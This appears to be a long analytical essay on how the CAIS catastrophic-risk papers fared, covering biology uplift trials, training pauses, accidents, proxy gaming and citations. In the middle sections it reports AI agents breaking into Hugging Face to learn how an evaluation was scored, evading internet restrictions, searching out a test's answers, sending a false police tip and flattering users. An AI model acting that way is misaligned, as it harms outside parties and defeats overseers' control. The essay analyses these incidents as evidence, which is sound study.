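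Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone and were given goals, such as keeping human cells alive, but no instructions for reaching them. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

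Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would do so with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and the help AI would give.

Those numbers make the trial look like stronger evidence of no effect than it is, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were some signs of benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference narrowly within what chance could produce, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled the results afterward, they estimated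 that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Even the top of that range is far below a factor of ten, so the claim about orders of magnitude looks wrong for these models and these users. The fact that five people succeeded without AI also suggests that instructions may not be the main thing most would-be attackers lack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the steps, and did not ask anyone to set up a laboratory, a task that would have been a serious obstacle for an amateur.

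The trial doesn't settle the question, mainly because of the models it used. Most of them dated from the first half of 2025, and the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the last weeks of the trial. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that later models may make less often. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn how healthy cells look from a video than from text.

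Developers have since rated their models as more dangerous. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. These ratings fit what the overview expected of later models. But they are a company's judgment of what its models could do, and in a 2025 trial, models that outscored experts on biology tests were of little use to beginners doing lab work. Repeating that trial with 2026 models would provide better evidence than further ratings.

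### Competition and the training pauses

The overview makes an unusually strong claim about competition. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside grant that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic care about safety, but write that these values "do not stand a chance" against evolutionary pressures. They cite OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure in 2019 and Anthropic's later decision that it had to sell products. The claim is so absolute that one leading company slowing down to its own disadvantage while a rival carried on would be enough to refute it.

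OpenAI did roughly that in August 2026. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic was arguing at the time that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

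The second pause was broader. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company would find it worthwhile to cut its data centers off from the internet on its own. He thought this would practically mean moving research teams into the data centers. OpenAI instead built a large stored copy of web material for its models to train on. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*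 (2026). In this case, the two rivals became more careful at about the same time.

There were also plenty of signs of haste. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. The September training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August. In November, California sued the company, alleging a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is one side's case in a lawsuit, but the overview makes the same accusation against the whole industry.

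Competition may even have encouraged the first pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, and researchers who worry about safety can work elsewhere. Because these researchers are scarce, they could push companies toward safety, as wary passengers pushed airlines.

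OpenAI's explanation is closer to the overview's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, praise competition for driving progress and giving people choice in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. But they also say that the September pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want shared standards so that a company that takes more precautions doesn't lose ground. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argued for safety regulation on the same grounds. OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its rivals, so its account is not neutral. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and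 said that this had nothing to do with any incident.

The strong claim, that safety stands no chance, was therefore wrong, at least for delays of a few weeks at companies that could absorb them. The milder claim, that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, has support from the companies themselves. Nobody can say whether they would have been safer without competition, because every similar company has rivals. A pause long enough to lose a company its lead would be a much harder test than either of OpenAI's pauses.

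### Accidents

In its chapter on organizations, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, even without competition or malice, and that the aim should be to keep them from growing into catastrophes. In a minor accident before the paper appeared, OpenAI researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of a reward while tidying up code, and the system spent the night learning to write hateful and sexually explicit text. Predicting more accidents was therefore not bold, but a few years without any at the leading companies would have counted against the prediction.

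In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, described in *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), a Claude model sent an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did no harm because it was marked as spam, but two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it, a delay that could have let a more serious accident spread.

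OpenAI had a different kind of failure with a model trained to work on long tasks. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited use by its own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before release had missed, so it paused access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in one case the model found some stuck programs and issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run. OpenAI argued that gradual release had worked, because the company found the problems before many people had access. The overview recommends gradual release for the same reason.

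California's attorney general counts 80 incidents at OpenAI that he says showed a loss of control. The count comes from a party to a lawsuit, and it can't be compared with other counts because there is no common definition of an incident. But the companies' own disclosures are enough to support the overview's claim.

The incidents also blur the overview's distinction between accidents and rogue AIs. In the September incident, people had left a gap in the agent's restrictions, and the agent had searched for one. Either better engineering or an agent that stopped when told it couldn't go further would have prevented the incident.

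The overview's proposal that companies should have to make a positive case for the safety of a training run before starting it has since gained support. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, OpenAI says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such documents are standard in aviation and nuclear power, so OpenAI may not have taken the idea from the overview. They can also fail, as OpenAI's existing safety case for the September run did. That safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

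None of these accidents has become a catastrophe, and someone who shared LeCun's confidence in step-by-step engineering could see them as part of that process. Both his view and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* would lead one to expect such accidents, so they do little to settle which is right about whether the process will prevent a catastrophe.

### Proxy gaming

The boat-racing system had gamed its score years before the overview came out, so the open question was whether better systems would game their scores less or more. The overview would have been wrong if those systems had understood what people wanted and simply done it.

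METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI now lists reward hacking, which is much the same as proxy gaming, among the behaviors it expects to create increasingly serious risk.

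The boat harmed nobody outside its game, but the agents of 2026 broke into another company's systems, apparently because they gave more weight to a score than to whose computers they were using. The break-in is good support for the overview's argument that more capable systems will find more loopholes and do more damage by using them. It also comes closer than the other events to the large version of a claim, because the overview predicts that a rogue AI would harm outsiders as a side effect of chasing a measure. But Business Standard explained in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in an isolated test area. The break-in is therefore better evidence of what such agents are inclined to do than of what the products on sale will do.

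The September incident fits the theory less well. The agent's task was to identify a person from clues. When its searches failed, it guessed which published test the question came from and looked through the test's data for the answer. It then sought help from an outside chatbot. Although this resembles proxy gaming, OpenAI said that the reward in that run already penalized the behavior correctly. If so, the agent wasn't gaming the measure in the overview's sense, because it lost points for breaking the rule. It may have learned the behavior from other tasks that rewarded persistence. In that case, a better measure would not be enough to prevent such behavior, and the problem would be harder to fix than the overview suggests.

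Alignment tests are proxies too, and Hendrycks had warned that systems might behave well only when they recognized a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares test results with real use. Models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, whereas Hendrycks's argument would suggest the opposite. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. The comparison covers only one kind of behavior in one company's models, and that company did the evaluation. Still, it is early evidence for Boudry's side of his disagreement with Hendrycks over whether improving test scores mean improving behavior.

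### Seeming useful

Hendrycks expects competition to favor AIs that only seem useful, including those that flatter users. The overview adds that people will grow attached to charming AIs and resist efforts to remove them. Both claims would be weaker if users rated flattering responses lower, or if developers reliably removed flattery before release.

OpenAI ran something close to an experiment on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small number of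 users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

Selection favored flattery at two levels. The ratings shaped the model during training, and the user trial then helped the new version replace the old one. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between flattery and fitness was positive, as Hendrycks predicted.

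GPT-4o's behavior also supports Cowen and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, since it was aimed at pleasing people and showed no sign of power-seeking. The case further shows that a single update can unintentionally make a model please people in ways that don't serve them.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the update after users complained in public, and promised to test for flattery in future. Boudry and Friederich would call this ordinary breeding. But the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the chatbot. Harris's model concerns deception that fools the judges, which users wouldn't notice and so couldn't complain about.

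The prediction about attachment was fairly accurate too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users' attachment delayed its removal by only about six months. That falls well short of the overview's scenario, in which nobody can switch the AIs off.

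### Who changed their position

These events have changed some companies' positions more visibly than any academic's. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Axios quoted two people on the pause: Freedman, who founded an AI company, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Neither was among the academics who dismissed the danger in 2023.

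Those academics had no compelling reason to change their views. LeCun already distrusted the design of systems like ChatGPT, so he could see the incidents as confirmation. Mitchell's position is slightly harder to defend, because she had found only deliberate misuse plausible, and no malicious person directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the social protections she was counting on have held so far.

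| Claim | Modest version | Strong or catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|
| AI multiplies the number of people able to make biological weapons | Little or no gain for novices with mid-2025 models | No comparable trial of 2026 models |
| Competition erodes safety | Supported: companies say caution is costly | Wrong that safety values stand no chance |
| Organizations will have accidents | Clearly borne out | No accident has grown into a catastrophe |
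| AIs game proxies | Borne out, with real harm to another company | Some support for the mechanism, none for an irreversible loss of control |
| Selection rewards seeming useful | Borne out by GPT-4o | People still decide which models survive |

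## Citations and how later papers use them

Few machine-learning academics responded to the CAIS papers in print, but a fair number of researchers have cited them. Researchers commit themselves to much less by citing a paper than by replying to it, and a citation is often only a name at the end of a sentence. Still, it shows that they knew of the paper and thought it worth mentioning.

### How often researchers cite the papers

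The best dated citation count comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a collection of documents that classify the risks of AI, compiled by a team led from MIT. The 2026 version, published in the journal *Patterns*, covers 74 documents and uses Google Scholar citation counts to identify the most cited. The overview had 225 citations on 21 November 2025, the ninth-highest count in the collection.

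A 2021 DeepMind paper on the ethical and social risks of language models had the most citations, 1,106, and had collected about two and a half times as many per year as the overview. Another DeepMind-led team posted a paper on testing models for extreme risks a month before the overview, and it had 173. Hendrycks and Mazeika's "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" is in the collection but not among the 20 most cited, so it had at most 122. They wrote that paper for researchers and the overview for the public, and the overview has drawn far more citations. Timing may explain much of the difference, since ChatGPT came out between the two.

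There is no reliable dated citation count for the natural-selection paper. Slattery and colleagues' collection omits it because they left out works about a single category of risk, and the collection doesn't cover the authors' technical papers either. A comparison with those papers would be lopsided anyway, because researchers normally cite a benchmark such as MMLU whenever they report a score on it, even if they don't discuss the paper.

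The overview's 225 citations are a good number for a survey of risks, but small compared with the field's output. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 3,146 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences in 2024 and part of 2025. Even if all 225 citing works were among those papers, they would make up only about 7% of the total. The real share must be lower, because Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints, journal articles and work in other fields.

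Machine-learning researchers could easily have come across both papers. Hendrycks filed them on arXiv under "Computers and Society" but cross-listed them under artificial intelligence and machine learning, where researchers in those fields look for new work.

A paper that attacks the overview adds as much to its citation count as one that relies on it, so the count measures attention rather than agreement. Google Scholar also includes authors' citations of their own earlier work. The natural-selection paper has drawn attention from critics as well as supporters. An essay in Quillette calls it "seminal" but argues against its main conclusion. In the forum version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry calls it "long and fascinating" and then rejects most of it.

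### What the citing papers use them for

Reading the citing works is more informative than counting them. Seven scholarly works that cite one or both papers use them in four ways: as a passing reference, as a source of risk categories, as the basis for an argument, and as a position to disagree with.

| Work | CAIS paper it cites | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Overview | Passing reference in the introduction; borrowed descriptions of risks |
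| *What Is AI Safety?* | Overview | Passing reference, in a paper that disagrees with the framing |
| Harris's theory of self-designing AI | Natural-selection paper | Passing reference, before a new model of the problem |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment | Both | Argument built on the papers |
| *Evolvable AI* and the reply to Boudry, both by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Natural-selection paper | Argument built on the paper |
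| *The Selfish Machine* | Natural-selection paper | Disagreement |

This sample is small and not random. All seven works deal with AI evolution or with how to define and classify AI risk, so they probably discuss the papers in more depth than most citing works do. None comes from ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The sample therefore can't show what share of citations are passing references, or how the papers are received in machine-learning venues.

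Some of the references are brief. Slattery and colleagues open by saying that possible risks range from plagiarism to pandemics, and they cite the overview for pandemics. In the same paragraph, they cite the extinction statement as one sign of the attention that AI risk has received. Neither citation shows whether they find the arguments convincing.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who co-edited the special issue on AI safety, cite the overview as a source for a list of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which includes bioterrorism, cyberterrorism, state surveillance and autonomous warfare. The list covers misuse and automated warfare but leaves out careless organizations and the competitive pressure that is central to the overview's argument. When they discuss AI systems that are themselves dangerous, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom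 and others, but not the overview.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also disagree with the overview's conception of the field. They define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI. They object when safety researchers describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. The overview does the first in its title and much of the second in its chapter on organizations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these habits marginalize research on bias, privacy and misinformation, although it prevents harm too, and that politicians should hear from researchers who study these problems as well as from those who study catastrophes.

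Someone could agree that every hazard in the overview is real and still object that the field should be defined more broadly. The practical dispute is about whose research gets called "AI safety" and gets the funding and political influence that come with the name.

Of the works that build on the papers, the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues uses them most rigorously, because it tests one of their claims. *Evolvable AI* relies on Hendrycks to support its own warning. Harris depends on Hendrycks least, because the mathematics would hold without the citation.

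In the sample, the disagreement and the most detailed replies come from philosophers. Roytburg and Miller, one of whom works in Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department, describe the origins of AI safety at some length but cite neither of the CAIS risk papers. They trace the field's concern with existential risk to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to a 2016 paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They do cite "Safetywashing", a study of safety benchmarks that Hendrycks, Mazeika and others published at NeurIPS in 2024. One reference list is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Hendrycks's expectation in 2021 that technical work would reach machine-learning researchers more easily than arguments about existential risk.

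### Risk classifications and official reports

None of the seven works adopts the overview's four categories as its own framework, although the categories are simple to remember and a classification is the part of a survey that other authors can most easily reuse. Slattery and colleagues come closest, taking individual risks from the overview and sorting them into their own categories.

Their database search didn't find the overview, but experts they consulted recommended it. The omission may reflect the search terms more than the paper, because the search looked for "framework", "taxonomy" and "review" and could easily miss an "overview". Its lack of peer review isn't unusual in the collection, which contains 26 preprints and 25 peer-reviewed articles.

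Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents and classified them by cause and by type of harm. For causes, they started from a scheme that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, and recorded whether a person or an AI brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. For types of harm, they started from a later DeepMind classification of risks from language models, and used seven domains with 24 subdomains.

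A later paper that divides the causes of AI risk into four similar categories may not have drawn on CAIS's work at all, because Yampolskiy's scheme closely resembles the overview's. He wrote that an AI could become dangerous on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. The overview lists intentional, accidental, environmental or structural, and internal causes. Yampolskiy's environmental category covers outside factors in general, while the overview's mainly covers competition.

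Slattery and colleagues dropped the environmental cause from the repository after trying to apply Yampolskiy's scheme, because coders used "environment" mainly to record that nobody in particular had acted. They made competition a type of harm instead. In the database, 65% of the risks under "competitive dynamics" have a human cause and 10% an AI cause, with the rest mixed or unclear. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside would probably object, since they argue that the pressure of a race can produce a disaster that no participant chose. The coders marked 40% of the competitive-dynamics risks as intentional and 45% as unintentional, a nearly even split that one would expect if the overview is right that races don't fit neatly under either heading.

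The repository draws on the overview most heavily in its description of competition. The passage quotes the overview in a warning that companies may put short-term goals first to "secure their positions and survive", and cites it three more times. Elsewhere, the repository cites the overview alongside other works on biological weapons, totalitarian control and proxy gaming.

Slattery and colleagues found six of their 24 subdomains in the overview, compared with an average of eight across the collection. The table shows how common each of the six is and whether they also found it in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific synthesis for governments. Bengio is the report's first author.

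| Subdomain found in the overview | Share of documents in the repository | In the 2025 International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Yes |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | Yes |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% | Yes |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | Yes |
| Governance failure | 27% | No |
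| Competitive dynamics | 21% | No |

The overview shares most of its subjects with the International AI Safety Report, but that isn't evidence of borrowing. About half of the documents that Slattery and colleagues included discuss weapons or AI systems with goals of their own, and some of them predate the overview. The absence of competition from the report is more interesting, because the overview emphasizes the AI race. Slattery and colleagues didn't find competition in the report's 2024 edition either, or in the documents from the British government and the US standards agency, but they did find it in a framework from a Chinese national standards committee. These results cover only what each document lists as a risk, so a report could still discuss competition as an obstacle to managing the other risks.

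Inclusion in the repository also doesn't imply endorsement. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any risk is, though they say the field needs such estimates. As an example of such estimates for catastrophic risks, they cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, not the overview. They list only twelve documents that explicitly define risk. The list includes "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", which defines risk as the hazard multiplied by people's exposure and vulnerability to it, but not the overview.

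The repository's team had some ties to the AI safety movement. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the work but had no part in the analysis, and one author is at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Another author, Stephen Casper, is an AI researcher at MIT, so the repository is one of the clearer cases of a computer scientist helping to use the overview in scholarly work, though many of its other authors come from psychology and policy.

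### Separate research communities

The overview covers three of the repository's seven domains of harm. Slattery and colleagues coded nothing in it as discrimination, privacy or misinformation (unintended falsehoods). AI ethics researchers have worked on those subjects for years, mostly at different conferences and with different co-authors from AI safety researchers. If the two groups rarely meet, the CAIS papers could be familiar to one and almost unread by the other.

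Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and two that specialize in AI ethics. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard the irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They classified a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. Just under 10% were mixed. They labeled authors the same way, by adding up the terms in their papers.

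Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same group. Homophily was 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. It would have been roughly half if the purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen one another at random, so authors strongly preferred to work with their own side.

Roytburg and Miller's overall figure of 83% of collaborations within a group is higher than the figure for either group alone, which was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. This is because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total. For every such collaboration there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%, were within a group. The arithmetic works only if every collaboration belongs to one of those three types. But 51% of the authors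 in the network were mixed, so the calculation must have left them out or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the overall figure doesn't show that half of the regular authors had used the vocabulary of both fields.

The other results point to a real but more modest gap:

- Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.
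- The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors.
- When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

None of this directly shows who cites CAIS, because Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, and researchers often cite people they have never met. They also left out preprints, so neither CAIS paper is in their data. At most, one can infer that news of the papers would have spread more easily through personal contact among safety researchers than from them to ethics researchers. The half of authors with ties to both fields had plenty of opportunity to hear of the papers.

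Roytburg and Miller also complain that international reports on AI safety focus on control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report. This seems too harsh, since Slattery and colleagues found that the report covers unfair discrimination, privacy, inequality and environmental harm. It covers 11 of their subdomains, nearly twice as many as the overview. The complaint would be much fairer if aimed at the overview, which is deliberately limited to catastrophes.

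A second study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), did include preprints and examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. It covered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, including work by 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The study classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to separate agendas, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 were confrontational.

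Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show intent. A paper got the lowest engagement score if it never mentioned the other field, and a researcher reporting a new method for detecting unusual inputs may have had no reason to mention it. Papers that cite the other field only in passing also score low, so an ethics paper could mention the overview in its introduction and still count as disengaged.

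The number of confrontational papers is a better guide to how CAIS's work was received. Fewer than 1% of the papers openly attacked the other side, even though the dispute between safety and ethics was loud in the press. Machine-learning venues have no detailed rebuttals of the overview, but they rarely publish detailed rebuttals of either side's work by the other. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be confrontational, so a rebuttal is most likely to appear at an AI ethics conference.

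## Use in university courses and at workshops

Assigning a paper takes more commitment than citing it, because the teacher spends class time on it. Teachers may assign a paper because it is clear, represents a view students ought to know, or makes a good target for criticism. Its presence on a syllabus therefore shows that the teacher found it useful, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

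When CAIS posted the two papers, hardly any university taught AI alignment. Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher, taught the subject at the University of Toronto in winter 2024 (University of Toronto, *Past Courses*). In *About This Course* (2024), he estimated that this was only the fifth time a major university had offered it as a regular course, and that three of the other four courses were less than six months old. Teachers therefore had few chances to adopt either paper in its first year, so later syllabi are better evidence of how widely the papers were taught.

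### Courses that use the papers

The fullest use of the overview in a technical course was in Yu-Xiang Wang's data science course on the safety of generative AI, taught at UC San Diego in fall 2025. The schedule in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) has one session on existential threats and three on watermarking, which means marking AI output so that people can detect it later. In *Lecture 12 Existential Threats*, Wang (2025) introduces catastrophic risk with the overview's four categories and comments that the first three are "not specific to AI" and apply to other technology too, while rogue AI is "somewhat unique".

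This is one of very few recorded comments by a machine-learning academic on the overview itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside could accept it for organizational risks, where they take most of their evidence from spacecraft, reactors and chemical plants. They would probably resist it for the AI race, because part of their argument there is that AI agents, unlike reactors, could come to compete with people.

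Wang's technical material is nearly all about the fourth category. The lecture covers whether weak teachers can train strong students, whether AI can improve itself, whether progress from larger models will continue, and whether AI can deceive. One example is a small grid game with a winning square worth 1 point and a losing square worth −1. If each move subtracts 0.04 points, the best strategy is to head for the winning square and stay well away from the losing one. If the penalty is 2 points per move, it is to end the game as quickly as possible, even by stepping into the losing square. The game illustrates the same point as the overview's boat race, and students can work it out for themselves.

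Wang also presented the skeptics' views. The slides show Turing Award winners on both sides, compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, and link to Narayanan and Kapoor's article on why probabilities of extinction are unreliable. A student presented the case for alarm, and Wang asked the rest of the class whether they agreed. However, the critics in the lecture were responding to the general fear of AI catastrophe, not to the overview.

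In winter 2024, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught a nine-session course at the University of Chicago on threats to civilization, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. In *Are We Doomed?*, Holz and Evans (2024) list the overview last among five optional readings for the week on AI, when Geoffrey Hinton was the guest. None of that week's readings was by a skeptic. The main ones were a paper by Bengio, Hinton and others, an essay by Stuart Russell arguing that experts who dismiss superintelligence are wrong, and a short page from CAIS's website that summarizes the overview. That page introduced students to the overview's four categories even if they didn't read the paper.

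On 17 February 2026, almost three years after Hendrycks's natural-selection paper came out, Mahler Revsine gave a talk on it to a Johns Hopkins group that studies deep learning in genomics. People in that field know both natural selection and machine learning, so they are well placed to judge the paper's argument. Revsine evidently thought the paper worth presenting to colleagues, but the public record contains only the talk's title, the slides and a link to the paper, with no account of the group's reaction.

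### Courses that leave both papers out

Most of the computer-science courses with public reading lists include neither paper, even when they use CAIS's other work. One example is *AI Safety & Alignment*, a Princeton seminar that Elad Hazan taught in fall 2023, when the overview was only a few months old. (The date comes from the references in *AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 lecture from the Chinese University of Hong Kong.) The seminar's readings include the extinction statement and a section of criticism, with Zador and LeCun's "Don't Fear the Terminator" and a recording of the Munk Debate. Students could thus compare CAIS's position with its critics' without reading CAIS's longer case for it.

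In spring 2025, Peter Henderson taught a Princeton seminar, *COS 598A*, in which students debated papers. Two students defended each paper and two attacked it, and the class scored it before and after the debate on a scale like the one conference reviewers use. Henderson told the critics to be precise, for example by naming the experiments a paper lacked. The suggested papers included four that Hendrycks co-wrote, one of them on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, but not the overview or the natural-selection paper.

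The lack of experiments in the CAIS papers can't fully explain their limited use in courses, because instructors assign other work without experiments. Henderson's weeks on governance include law review articles about liability and antitrust. Boaz Barak's fall 2025 course at Harvard and Chenhao Tan's spring 2026 course at the University of Chicago both assign "Scheming AIs", a long conceptual report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether models might fake good behavior during training in order to gain power. Tan pairs it with an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", according to the course schedule.

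The difference may be in subject matter. Carlsmith's report concerns one way a trained model could go wrong, which a computer-science student could try to detect or prevent. Three of the overview's four categories are about what people, companies and armies do. Grosse made a distinction similar to Wang's, though not in discussing the overview. Grosse wrote that arms races, misinformation and unemployment follow from what people built AI to do, whereas the Toronto course was about general systems that might pursue goals without human oversight. Grosse also preferred papers like those at NeurIPS "where possible". Stanford's introductory course on AI safety also builds mainly on technical research papers, according to Stanford University (2025).

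Barak recommended Hendrycks's textbook in print, but it isn't among the readings posted for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025). This may be because the course requires students to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, while CAIS wrote the textbook for readers with no technical background. Barak, who also works at OpenAI, does cover several of the overview's subjects in the course, including military AI, surveillance and persuasion.

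| Course | Field and date | CAIS risk papers | Related readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, UC San Diego | Data science, fall 2025 | Overview's categories in one lecture | Narayanan and Kapoor's critique |
| Holz and Evans, Chicago | Astronomy, sociology and others, winter 2024 | Overview, optional | CAIS's web summary, as a main reading |
| Hazan, Princeton | Computer science, fall 2023 | Neither | Extinction statement; a section of critics |
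| Henderson, Princeton | Computer science, spring 2025 | Neither | Technical papers by Hendrycks and others |
| Barak, Harvard | Computer science, fall 2025 | Neither | "Representation Engineering", which Hendrycks co-wrote |
| Tan, Chicago | Computer science, spring 2026 | Neither | Carlsmith, Christiano, "Concrete Problems" |

None of the six courses requires either paper. Only one lists the overview as a reading, and it is not mainly a computing course. Six courses are too few to support a percentage, and teachers who post their syllabi may differ from those who don't.

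### Student groups and outside programs

The overview does much better in reading groups run by people who already care about AI safety. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, lists it as one of five core items in its *Week 4*, along with the extinction statement and an introductory video on instrumental convergence. The core list includes no critics. The eight-week program carries no credit, and MAIA promises participants no work between meetings (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). The overview is dozens of pages long, so most participants probably read only parts of it.

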